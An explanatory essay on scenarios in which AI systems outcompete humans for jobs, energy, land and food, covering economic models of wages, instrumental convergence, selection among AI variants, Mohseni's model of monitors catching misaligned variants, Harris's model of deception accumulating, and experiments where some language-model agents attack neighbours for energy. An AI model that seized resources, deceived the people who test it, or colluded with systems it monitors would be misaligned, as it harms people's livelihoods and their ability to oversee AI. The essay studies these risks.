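# AI systems as economic rivals of humans: competition for jobs, energy and food

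## The scenario and the steps it requires

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have for decades considered a future in which machines can do every job that humans do, and in which many AI systems work, trade and acquire property alongside people. One fear is that these systems might compete with humans for paid work, and then for the energy, land and food that people buy with their wages, until people could no longer pay for what keeps them alive. This scenario requires only that other buyers can outbid humans in the market, so it could happen without anyone declaring war on humanity.

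### Two statements of the scenario

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a short version of the scenario in *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), which forecast that machines would reach human levels of intelligence by 2040 and surpass them by 2050. He writes that after the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, and that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free marketplace. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and humans who could not afford the necessities of life would die out. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted this passage at length in the magazine *Wired*, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy,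 2000).

Moravec's claim holds only if the state does not intervene. He noted that real marketplaces are not completely free, because governments tax, and he thought taxation could support humans "in high style" on the output of robots, perhaps for a long while. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he had already described how voters would tax the robot industries, pay the money out as pensions, and lower the retirement age towards birth. He was also less troubled by the outcome than most people who cite him. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he calls the machines humanity's "mind children" and expects humans to bow out eventually, after a comfortable retirement.

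Moravec's 1993 article forecasts the opposite, a collapse in the prices of food and manufactured goods, because robots produce so cheaply and jobless humans have so little to spend. At the extreme, warehouses fill with essentials that nobody can buy. This forecast assumes that robots consume little, so humans remain the customers and lack only money. In the passage from *Robot*, the robot industries are customers too, because they need raw inputs for their own growth. As a result, even humans with a modest income go hungry in the later version, whereas in the 1993 version only those with no income do.

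Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, sort imagined events that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing (*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In their example of a catastrophe that nobody intends, language models, the systems behind chatbots, handle much business correspondence by 2026. From 2027 humanoid robots become common assistants, and people come to see them as friends. People then debate whether robots are sentient, and more and more jurisdictions grant certain robots legal rights equal to those of humans. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They overtake humans in almost every remaining task of economic value and become the main producers and consumers.

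By then, humans are a minority of customers and voters. In region after region, farming is less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food supplies dwindle, and pollution that is harmless to machines rises in some places. Some humans protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests", but most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects within a few years of agriculture ending as an industry.

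Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as a possibility that people can work to avoid. The story gives dates but no probabilities or calculations, so it isn't evidence of how fast anything would happen. It is useful for showing a mechanism, which here starts with legal changes and only later affects farming. Robots can buy land and vote because humans gave them those rights. Moravec assumed in 1993 that humans would not give robots the vote. He saw no motive for doing so, and he counted the vote among the few advantages that humans would keep. If he is right about that, a human majority can still tax solar farms or protect wheat fields.

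The actual situation in 2026 is some way from either story. AI systems now carry out long software and research tasks largely on their own, but people still choose the goals and often have to step in, and companies own the hardware, pay for the electricity and keep the revenue. The September 2026 economics paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* still treats AI that transforms the whole economy as a future development.

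### Many powers or one

Both stories are multipolar scenarios, futures with many powerful AI systems, or organisations that AI systems run, in which none controls the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for the opposite case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no other power could thwart.

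A singleton, like a liberal democracy, may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, so the number of AI systems does not determine whether a world is a singleton or multipolar. A multipolar world differs in having no one at the top who can make a rule and enforce it on everybody. Bostrom holds that the one property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, and competition for resources is such a problem. For example, every AI-run company might accept a limit on the farmland used for solar panels if its rivals kept to it too. A singleton could impose that limit. Without a singleton, each company gains by building on a little more land than it promised, and the limit may not last.

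This does not make a singleton safe, because a bad one would bring down a whole civilisation with it. It is also unclear whether to expect a singleton or a multipolar outcome. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the eleventh chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

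That chapter examines the multipolar case, assuming that machines able to replace human workers are cheap and arrive rapidly, that governments regulate little, and that the law strongly protects property. This protection stops a machine from seizing a human's farm, but it also covers whatever the machines or their owners have lawfully bought.

### Wages, rent and subsistence

Most of the argument relies on a few terms from economics, which a farm with invented figures can explain. Ten workers harvest 100 tonnes of grain a year, and an eleventh raises the harvest to 106 tonnes. The marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work, is therefore 6 tonnes. In a competitive market the wage (the price of labour) equals that amount, because an employer who paid more would lose money on the last worker and one who paid less would lose workers to a rival. Since the eleven workers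 are interchangeable, each earns 6 tonnes, so together they earn 66 tonnes. The other 40 tonnes go to the landowner as rent, the income from owning a fixed factor. A fixed factor is an input, such as land, that investment cannot increase.

Now machines arrive that do the same work, and the farm grows to 100 workers, human and machine. The harvest rises to 250 tonnes, but the field is crowded and the hundredth worker adds only 1 tonne, so every worker's wage falls to 1 tonne. If a person needs 2 tonnes a year to live (the subsistence level), the human workers can no longer live on their wages, although the farm produces more than twice as much grain as before. The landowner's rent rises from 40 tonnes to 150.

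Machines need an income to keep running. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec imagined programs that trade their work for memory and computing cycles. Those that produce too little to cover their needs shrink and disappear, or merge with others. A farm robot would need electricity, repairs and eventual replacement. If these cost 1 tonne of grain a year, it pays to add robots only up to the hundredth. Economists call this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, because the population grows until each member gets only subsistence. This endangers humans in a mixed population, since growth stops at the machines' subsistence level, which may be far below the human one. The population could also reach that level quickly, because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. However, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a population tends to grow to its limit when newcomers draw on a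 common pool of resources, and this can be avoided if parents must provide for their offspring from their own resources.

The conclusion of the farm example depends heavily on holding land and technology constant. *What about the horses*, an essay that disputes the gloomy forecast, says that more labour lowers wages if the stock of capital and the level of technology stay the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, similarly says that wages could fall below subsistence if AI workers multiply faster than factories and infrastructure. Wages also need not fall steadily. In Hanson's growth model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first make human workers more productive and wages rise, and only later does replacement dominate. We could therefore infer little from rising wages today about wages under full automation, when machines can do all human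 work for less than humans now earn.

Bostrom compares humans in the later stage to horses. In a passage reprinted on the blog Afflictor, he recalls that carriages and ploughs first made horses more useful, and that cars and tractors then replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and many of the surplus animals went to meatpackers. Unlike horses, which could live only by their work, humans can own property and live off it. This is one reason why falling wages alone would not bring about the scenario.

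### The five steps

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of theories in which humans lose control to AI little by little, argues that such theories leave too much of the social mechanism unexplained. The charge fits the competition scenario unless its parts are laid out. For AI systems to displace humans through the market, five things must all be true:

1. AI systems seek resources for themselves, and do not merely handle them for human owners.
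2. Human wages fall below subsistence.
3. The price of energy, land or food rises beyond what humans can pay.
4. Humans lack other income, such as rent, dividends, pensions or public support.
5. Neither law nor bargaining protects them.

This scenario differs from extreme inequality among people because it requires AI systems to have demand of their own, meaning that they keep what they earn and buy things with it. If someone owns the robots on the farm and the robots buy nothing for themselves, the whole harvest still goes to humans, though perhaps to very few of them. Millions of people might then be destitute, but humans as a group would still own the economy.

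Falling wages and rising food prices harm workers in the same way, by reducing how much food an hour of work buys. Rising food prices also hurt pensioners, who do not depend on wages. A landowner may gain from both changes, as the figures for the farm show, because anyone who owns what the machines need can sell it. It therefore matters a great deal whether people have income besides wages. *Superintelligence 17* reports Bostrom's expectation that capital, including AI, would earn practically all income, making the humans who own it very wealthy, and that a small fraction of that wealth could support everyone else.

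Property rights protect owners only to the extent that they are enforced. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* raises the possibility that a human economy and an AI economy will share a finite planet and conflict over energy, land or minerals, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space. Sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights, seize all physical capital and set human incomes at any level it chose, possibly zero. Seizing resources is different from outbidding humans for them, but outbidding could lead to seizure, because a buyer who badly needs land and finds it expensive has a reason to take it without paying. The paper's policy proposals all assume that no such seizure occurs.

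The scenario requires all five conditions to hold, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent. People who lose their jobs may also lose savings and political influence, and in Critch and Tsimerman's story the losses of work, votes and farmland happen as a single process. Multiplying separate guesses would then understate the danger.

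The scenario does not require machines to hate humans or to plan together. A company that wants a wheat field for solar panels only has to outbid the farmer who would have sown it, and a thousand companies could do the same without ever communicating. Coordination might even make life easier for humans, because Moravec's robot industries drive up the price of matter, energy and space by bidding against one another, and a cartel of buyers would try to hold it down.

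## Why many AI systems might seek resources for themselves

An AI system would become an economic rival of humans only if it had its own demand for things that no human had asked for, such as more computers to run on. Companies in 2026 buy electricity for AI systems to make something people will pay for, and they have no reason to continue once people stop paying. A combine harvester burns a lot of diesel without competing with the farmer for fuel for much the same reason: the farmer buys the diesel, and stops when the harvest no longer covers the cost.

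In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich count an AI system as selfish to the extent that its own continued existence, and potentially its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. A chess program does not qualify, because it has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. An AI system could compete for resources without being selfish in this sense, since one that cared only about mathematics could want the same power station as one that cared only about itself. AI systems could become rivals because of the goals people give them, because they are easy to copy, or because the variants most inclined to acquire resources spread.

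### Goals that more resources serve

Suppose a company tells an AI system to prove as many theorems as it can. Each additional data centre would let it prove more, so the instruction gives the system a reason to acquire as much electricity as possible, even though it doesn't mention electricity. The same holds for a system told to maximise profits. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro generalised this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, among them gathering resources and staying in operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the point about staying in operation as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026).

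The argument is much weaker for goals that have a natural end. A system that has to fetch one cup of coffee needs very little, and nothing more once the coffee arrives. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, which Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, explicitly states and calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as an AI system becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value of that unit to people who need it to stay as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni accepts that the premise could be false. People could, for instance, give AI systems only tasks that a fixed budget can complete.

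Commercial convenience may lead firms to give AI systems open-ended goals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a firm whose AI system has produced successful advertisements for a year from detailed descriptions. The firm then finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on whatever worked before. To carry out such broad tasks, the system may also get access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Nobody in this example intends to build a system that seeks resources for itself, but a manager who wants to save time gives it an open-ended goal.

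Maarten Boudry, who wrote the *Quillette* article, objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. The argument shows that more resources would be useful to an AI system, but the system's training might not incline it to seek them. Most accountants could serve their clients better from a larger office. Few would break the law to get one, but plenty rent one when they can afford it. Similarly, an AI system with an open-ended goal and permission to reinvest its earnings could compete with humans for electricity by bidding for it, without breaking a rule or resisting anyone's control.

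### Cheap copying

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations, computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to behave as the originals would. Because emulations have human wants from the start, Hanson does not need to explain why they would look after themselves, and his argument is about how many of them there would be.

Suppose an emulated engineer costs $3 an hour to run, including hardware, and engineers earn $60 an hour (both figures are invented). At first, each new copy earns $57 an hour more than it costs, so people keep making copies. As with the robots on the farm, this stays profitable until the wage falls to the running cost, about $3. The preferences of most emulations make little difference to this outcome. Even if 999 of every 1,000 engineers refuse to be copied for such a wage, the one who agrees can supply enough copies to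 fill every job.

Ordinary software is at least as easy to copy as an emulation would be, and companies already run many copies of the same language model at once. Unlike Hanson's emulations, these copies earn nothing for themselves, because the companies collect the income. A company also gains by adding copies until the last one only covers its running cost, so cheap copying would raise the demand for electricity whoever owned the machines. Ownership determines where any surplus goes. People who receive dividends spend some of them on food and houses, while copies that owned themselves could spend everything on chips and on land to put them on. Cheap copying can explain why a population of machines would grow fast, but not why the machines would have goals of their own.

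### Selection among variants

Natural selection could lead AI systems to seek resources for themselves without anyone intending it. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions that together are enough for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect success (inheritance), and members with some traits must survive and multiply more than members with others (differential spread). These conditions don't require DNA, so they can apply to software.

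Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt AI agents to different jobs and restrict them in different ways, which produces variation. Developers keep successful designs and rivals copy them, which is a form of inheritance. Agents that help a company beat its competitors go into wider use, and the others disappear. Hendrycks compares an agent told not to break the law with one told only not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so on average it will do better, and other companies will adopt it. Meanwhile, firms cut back on human checks that have found no errors for months. AI systems could also pass through many generations in minutes, so selection could work far faster on them than on animals.

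The argument's other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Cooperation can also evolve, for example among relatives or animals that repay favours, but Hendrycks does not expect these mechanisms to make advanced AI systems care about humans. He concludes that a few careful developers cannot solve the problem by building altruistic systems, because others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Kinship might still lead AI systems to cooperate with each other, since copies of the same program are identical.

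Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, because puppies vary, they take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from this broad definition but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent being chooses.

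By one definition, a population is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet this definition because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers borrow ideas from unrelated systems and redesign large parts at once, whereas natural selection works mostly on small changes passed from parent to offspring.

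A domesticated population can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs for fighting, and that an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The outcome depends on what the people doing the selecting want. A developer who wants docile systems will tend to get them, but a company that wants profit may get whatever raises profit, including agents that misbehave without getting caught. Boudry and Friederich reply that ruthless competition between companies still differs from blind selection and need not have the same results, and they compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, two other risky technologies.

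An AI system that understood how developers choose between systems might also hide its selfishness to pass their tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is nearly circular, because a system has a motive to hide its selfishness only if it is already selfish. For selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

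In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London describes one way deception could build up. The paper models programs that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A receives enough computing power for three successors, and every later program in its line has one. Program B has only one successor, but every later program in its line has two. After two rounds, A's line leads by three programs to two. After three rounds, B's line leads by four to three, and it keeps doubling.

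In one version of the model, the computing power that a program's successors receive depends partly on how useful the program is and partly on how well it deceives the people who judge it. Selection increases both usefulness and deception. No program has to be selfish at the start, and humans control reproduction throughout, so domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense does not prevent deception from increasing. Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computing task that leaves no room for human judgement. Programs in the model cannot communicate or adjust their designs to how humans behave. The model also assumes that deception brings a reward, which would stop being true if developers learned to recognise and punish it.

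Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would resemble farm animals that escape and go feral, and blind selection could begin to favour selfishness. Selection might still not favour selfishness, because intelligent systems could plan their own development according to explicit criteria.

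In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They doubt that breeders could stay in control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains why. Farmers have bred animals for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction, such as higher milk yield in cows. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also make the systems harder to control. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* also reports a warning that AI systems and humans already share energy, computing power and data, and that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert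 resources that humans need to survive.

In a published comment, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the paper's view of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting early but does not establish how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to decide when a system is capable enough of evolving to need controls on its replication. Without such thresholds, the two sides have no agreed way to measure how close current systems are to uncontrolled evolution.

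### How much policing would keep selfish variants rare

Mohseni's model of selection among AI systems has two variants. The aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to humans and keeps 1 − *x*. The misaligned variant leaves humans nothing, but monitors detect it with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *s* of its resources, so it keeps 1 − *sq* on average. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, so selection favours the misaligned variant whenever *sq* is less than *x*.

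Suppose aligned variants leave 5 per cent of their resources to humans, while misaligned variants leave nothing but lose half their resources if monitors catch them. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, misaligned variants lose 10 per cent on average. This is more than aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out. If the chance is 8 per cent, they lose only 4 per cent on average and take over. The two do equally well at a detection rate of 10 per cent.

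More generous AI systems would need stricter policing. If the aligned variants left humans 20 per cent, a variant that cheated would save four times as much, so monitors with the same penalty would have to catch more than 40 per cent of offenders.

The position is less stable if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors detect nothing, so detection falls as misaligned variants spread. If detection would be 20 per cent in a fully aligned population, the figures become:

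| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Average loss from sanctions | Result when aligned variants leave 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 8% | Misaligned variants decline |
| 40% | 12% | 6% | Misaligned variants decline |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | Tipping point |
| 60% | 8% | 4% | Misaligned variants take over |
| 80% | 4% | 2% | Misaligned variants take over |

The tipping point is 1 − *x*/(*sq*), with *q* at its starting value. Here that gives 1 − 0.05/0.10, or one half. Below that point, the population recovers unaided. A sudden shock, such as a faulty update that corrupted most of the monitors at once, could push the population past the tipping point, and nothing in the model would then bring it back. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

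Sanctions in this model include developers retiring a variant and customers leaving it, so the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe is a case of severe sanctions. If developers delete every misaligned variant they catch, *s* is 1, and a detection rate just above 5 per cent is enough to protect a 5 per cent share. On this reading, much of their disagreement with Hendrycks is about how often developers would catch a misaligned variant. The condition also matters only if variants use what they keep to grow. In 2026 an AI system spreads because companies choose to run it, and they would probably stop using a system that kept its revenue.

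One well-aligned AI system would not be enough, according to a further result. When several AI systems care about humans to some degree, each would rather another system provided for them. The systems that give the most grow the slowest and end up with a smaller share of all resources. If even one AI system with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until people are no better off than before AI.

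Mohseni also simulated five variants as AI systems go from weak and dependent on humans, at time 0, to strong and independent of them, at time 1. At the start, 80 per cent of the population has an alignment score of at least 0.99 out of 1, and 1 per cent has a score of zero. Average human welfare drops below its level before AI at time 0.75 if the mix of variants stays fixed, at 0.68 with slow selection, at 0.49 with medium selection, and at 0.29 with fast selection.

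Mohseni chose these settings for illustration, so the times are not forecasts. The times also depend on the assumption that tests of AI systems get worse as the systems become more capable. The chance of detection under the simulation's formula is about 65 per cent at the start and below 1 per cent at the end. If the quality of testing stays constant, the drop comes later.

### Experiments with language-model agents

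Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when resources run short. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, gained 50 from a food source, and died if it ran out. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions listed these rules but set no goal, not even survival.

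The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half, and the other five models never did. One agent announced its attack with the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of its trials.

These results seem to come from only about six trials per condition, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. They also depend heavily on wording. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of its trials. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either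 wording.

In another test, the researchers told agents to collect treasure that lay beyond a strip of lethal poison. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe and a third of the time when it was poisoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both conditions, yet it attacked a neighbour for energy in half of a different set of trials. These results are hard to reconcile with a single survival instinct. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed survival reasoning from human writing, which would explain why their behaviour changes with the story the instructions seem to describe. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the agents could buy or sell anything, so the study is only indirect evidence of how AI systems would behave in a market.

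Agents can also waste a scarce resource without attacking one another. In GovSim, a 2024 set of experiments, groups of language-model agents shared a simulated resource such as a stock of fish, and most of the models exhausted it. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a simpler form of crowding. Each round, seven agents decided whether to use a shared resource that had room for between one and six of them, much as drivers might decide whether to head for a charging station without knowing how many chargers it has. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was room or held back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. Each experiment ran for 500 rounds from 20 random starting points.

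When the resource had room for fewer than half of the agents, groups of varied models that learned from their results overloaded it more often than the simplest group did. When it had room for clearly more than half, the varied groups hardly ever overloaded it. The comparison favours the simplest group, however, because Johnson matched average demand to capacity only for that group, by setting the chance that each member would use the resource.

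When the resource had room for only one agent, the most elaborate group overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet some of the group's members won 84.2 per cent of the time. Johnson describes this as individual success amid collective failure. But the agents that hold back are the ones that win an overloaded round, so most of these wins must have come from staying away, and the experiment provides no evidence that agents gain by grabbing the resource.

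The language models in Johnson's experiment were very small and only predicted the next number in a series of past demand figures. Separate code turned each prediction into an action. The results are therefore more about congestion than greed. Johnson adds that larger, more capable models did worse in a related test with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When AI systems would not compete

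If AI systems remain tools, any rivalry is between their owners. Mohseni's model still applies, but the other party is then the people who control the AI, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. These owners could bid up the price of electricity as high as independent machines would. But they also eat, grow old and have children, so at least some of the output would still feed humans.

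Many separate programs may act as one party. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might bargain together, and Hanson expects the copies of one emulated person to form a clan whose members trust each other. A million agents built on four models might then behave like four large buyers. If those four also merged, the result would be a singleton, which would have no other machines to bid against for farmland but could still seek it.

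AI systems can also cooperate without merging. In many of Masumori and Ikegami's trials without food, the two agents searched for energy together until both died. Cooperation among machines could worsen the problem Mohseni describes, because monitors that collude with the systems they watch do not report them.

AI systems might also agree to limit their numbers, because unlimited copying drives every copy's income down to its running cost and intelligent systems could foresee this. But each would gain by breaking the agreement. If every group of copies promises to stop at 1,000 and one secretly runs 1,050, that group earns about 5 per cent more and can grow faster than the others. A penalty of half the group's resources would deter this only if the chance of detection were about 10 per cent or higher, by the same reasoning as in Mohseni's model. Large data centres are hard to hide, which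 might make cheating easier to detect. A successful limit would raise the living standard of the machines that agreed to it, but they could set the limit high enough to use all the land that humans farm.

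## What happens to wages when machines can do all human work

On the invented farm, more workers meant a lower wage because the field and the technology stayed the same. In a whole economy, people and machines can build factories, roads and tools, and technology can improve. The effect of full automation on human wages therefore depends on what else grows along with the machine workforce and what can't grow.

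### The wage when land is fixed

Economists often describe output with a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, each exponent is the share of all income that goes to that input. If c, the exponent on land, is 0.05, landowners receive 5 per cent of all income.

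Machines that can do any human job count as labour here, even though companies buy them like other equipment. More equipment has usually raised wages. A tractor, for example, raises a farmhand's wage because somebody has to drive it. But a machine that drives itself and does everything else the farmhand could do has the same effect on the wage as another farmhand.

The wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the derivative of output with respect to L:

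wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

Now let labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same. The labour term changes by a factor of n^(a−1) and the capital term by n^b, so the wage changes by n^(a+b−1). Because the exponents sum to one, this equals n^(−c). To cancel the fall, A would have to grow by a factor of n^c. For a thousandfold expansion, the results are:

| Land exponent | Wage afterwards, as a share of the old wage | Rise in A that would cancel the fall | The same rise spread over 20 years |
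|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% | 1.4-fold | 1.7% a year |
| 0.10 | 50% | 2-fold | 3.5% a year |
| 0.30 | 13% | 7.9-fold | 10.9% a year |

If the land exponent is 0.05, fairly ordinary technical progress would offset the effect on wages of having a thousand times as many workers, but if it is 0.3, technology would have to improve for two decades at a pace no rich country has sustained.

These figures assume that the exponents never change. Land would then earn the same share of income however crowded the economy became, and people could go on replacing land with labour and capital for ever. For the wage to fall by 90%, labour and capital would have to grow about 2,150-fold if the land exponent is 0.3, but 10^20-fold if it is 0.05. No economy on Earth could grow 10^20-fold, so anyone who assumes a small land exponent and still expects starvation wages must think that land's share would rise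 as land became scarce, or that something else would push wages down. The formula also measures the wage in goods of all kinds. Measured in land, the wage would fall much further, which matters for the price of food.

### Barnett's forecast

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay by Matthew Barnett, uses this formula to argue that human wages will probably fall below what a person needs to survive. Barnett defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any that people invent later.

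Barnett expects AI to have two opposing effects on wages in the short run. It could lower them by adding workers faster than capital. Copies of an AI system can multiply as fast as companies make chips, and the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. If labour grew a thousandfold while capital stayed fixed, a production function with exponents of 0.65 for labour, 0.30 for capital and 0.05 for land implies that wages would fall to 9 per cent of their old level. However, the AI workers would also build railways and do research, which could raise wages. Since the Industrial Revolution, innovation has outpaced population growth and wages have risen, and Barnett thinks this could continue for many years after AGI arrives.

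He doesn't expect it to continue indefinitely, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, each additional machine mostly increases competition for a fixed supply of land and energy.

Similar crowding kept most people poor before the Industrial Revolution, but starvation reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. Barnett expects wages in a fully automated economy to keep falling towards the cost of running a machine, as they did on the farm. Barnett adds that comparative advantage, often cited as a reason humans would keep their jobs, does not guarantee that those jobs would pay enough to live on.

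Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are guesses rather than results of the formula. They already allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and a period in which people don't trust AI systems to govern or manage. The odds apply only to wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, public support or charity.

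The argument from physical limits supports an eventual fall in wages much better than a fall within a century. Productivity cannot grow by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, but over 100 years that rate only multiplies it by 2.7. The 2-in-3 figure therefore depends on a further assumption, such as AI researchers making most of the possible discoveries within decades while the machine population grows large enough to make land scarce. Full automation could plausibly cause both, but Barnett does not estimate when.

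### When more machines would raise wages

Mechanisation has raised wages in the past because machines needed people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, explains that if equipment is useless without workers, adding more of it per worker eventually increases output very little. In these models, wages can keep growing in the long run only if technology makes each worker more productive. Full automation would break this pattern, because capital could then produce goods without workers.

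Philip Trammell, an economist, worked out in 2025 which further assumptions make wages fall once that happens. One is about returns to scale, meaning how much output grows when labour and capital grow in the same proportion. The other is about how closely machines can replace people. Machines are perfect substitutes if a human adds exactly what some fixed number of machines would add. They are imperfect substitutes if they can produce everything on their own but a human still contributes something that grows more valuable as machines multiply. Trammell's table gives the effect on wages of having a great many productive machines:

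| Returns to scale | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Rise | Rise |

Wages can rise even as workers' share of output falls. For constant returns to scale and imperfect substitutes, Trammell uses the formula Y = (√M + √H)², where Y is output, M is the effective amount of machinery and H is the effective amount of human labour. With one unit of each, the wage is 2 and workers receive half of all output. If machinery grows to 100 units while human labour stays the same, the wage rises to 11 and workers' share falls to 9 per cent. With 10,000 units of machinery, the wage is 101, about 50 times its original level, and workers receive 1 per cent of output.

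Under perfect substitution and constant returns, adding robots is like adding people to the workforce. If capital per worker stays the same, so does the wage. The wage can change if robots take unusually much or little capital to build, because that affects how much equipment is left for each worker. Workers do much worse under decreasing returns, as in Y = √(M + H), where the wage falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the combined workforce grows from 1 to 100. The invented farm and Barnett's long run are both examples of decreasing returns.

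Trammell argues that many people confuse one industry with the whole economy when they conclude that nobody would pay a person a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If robots enter a single trade, its output becomes cheap and its wages fall. But if they enter every trade and returns are constant, a kilowatt-hour can produce a lot of valuable goods, so power-plant owners can charge a lot for it, and a person who competes with the robots can still earn as much as before.

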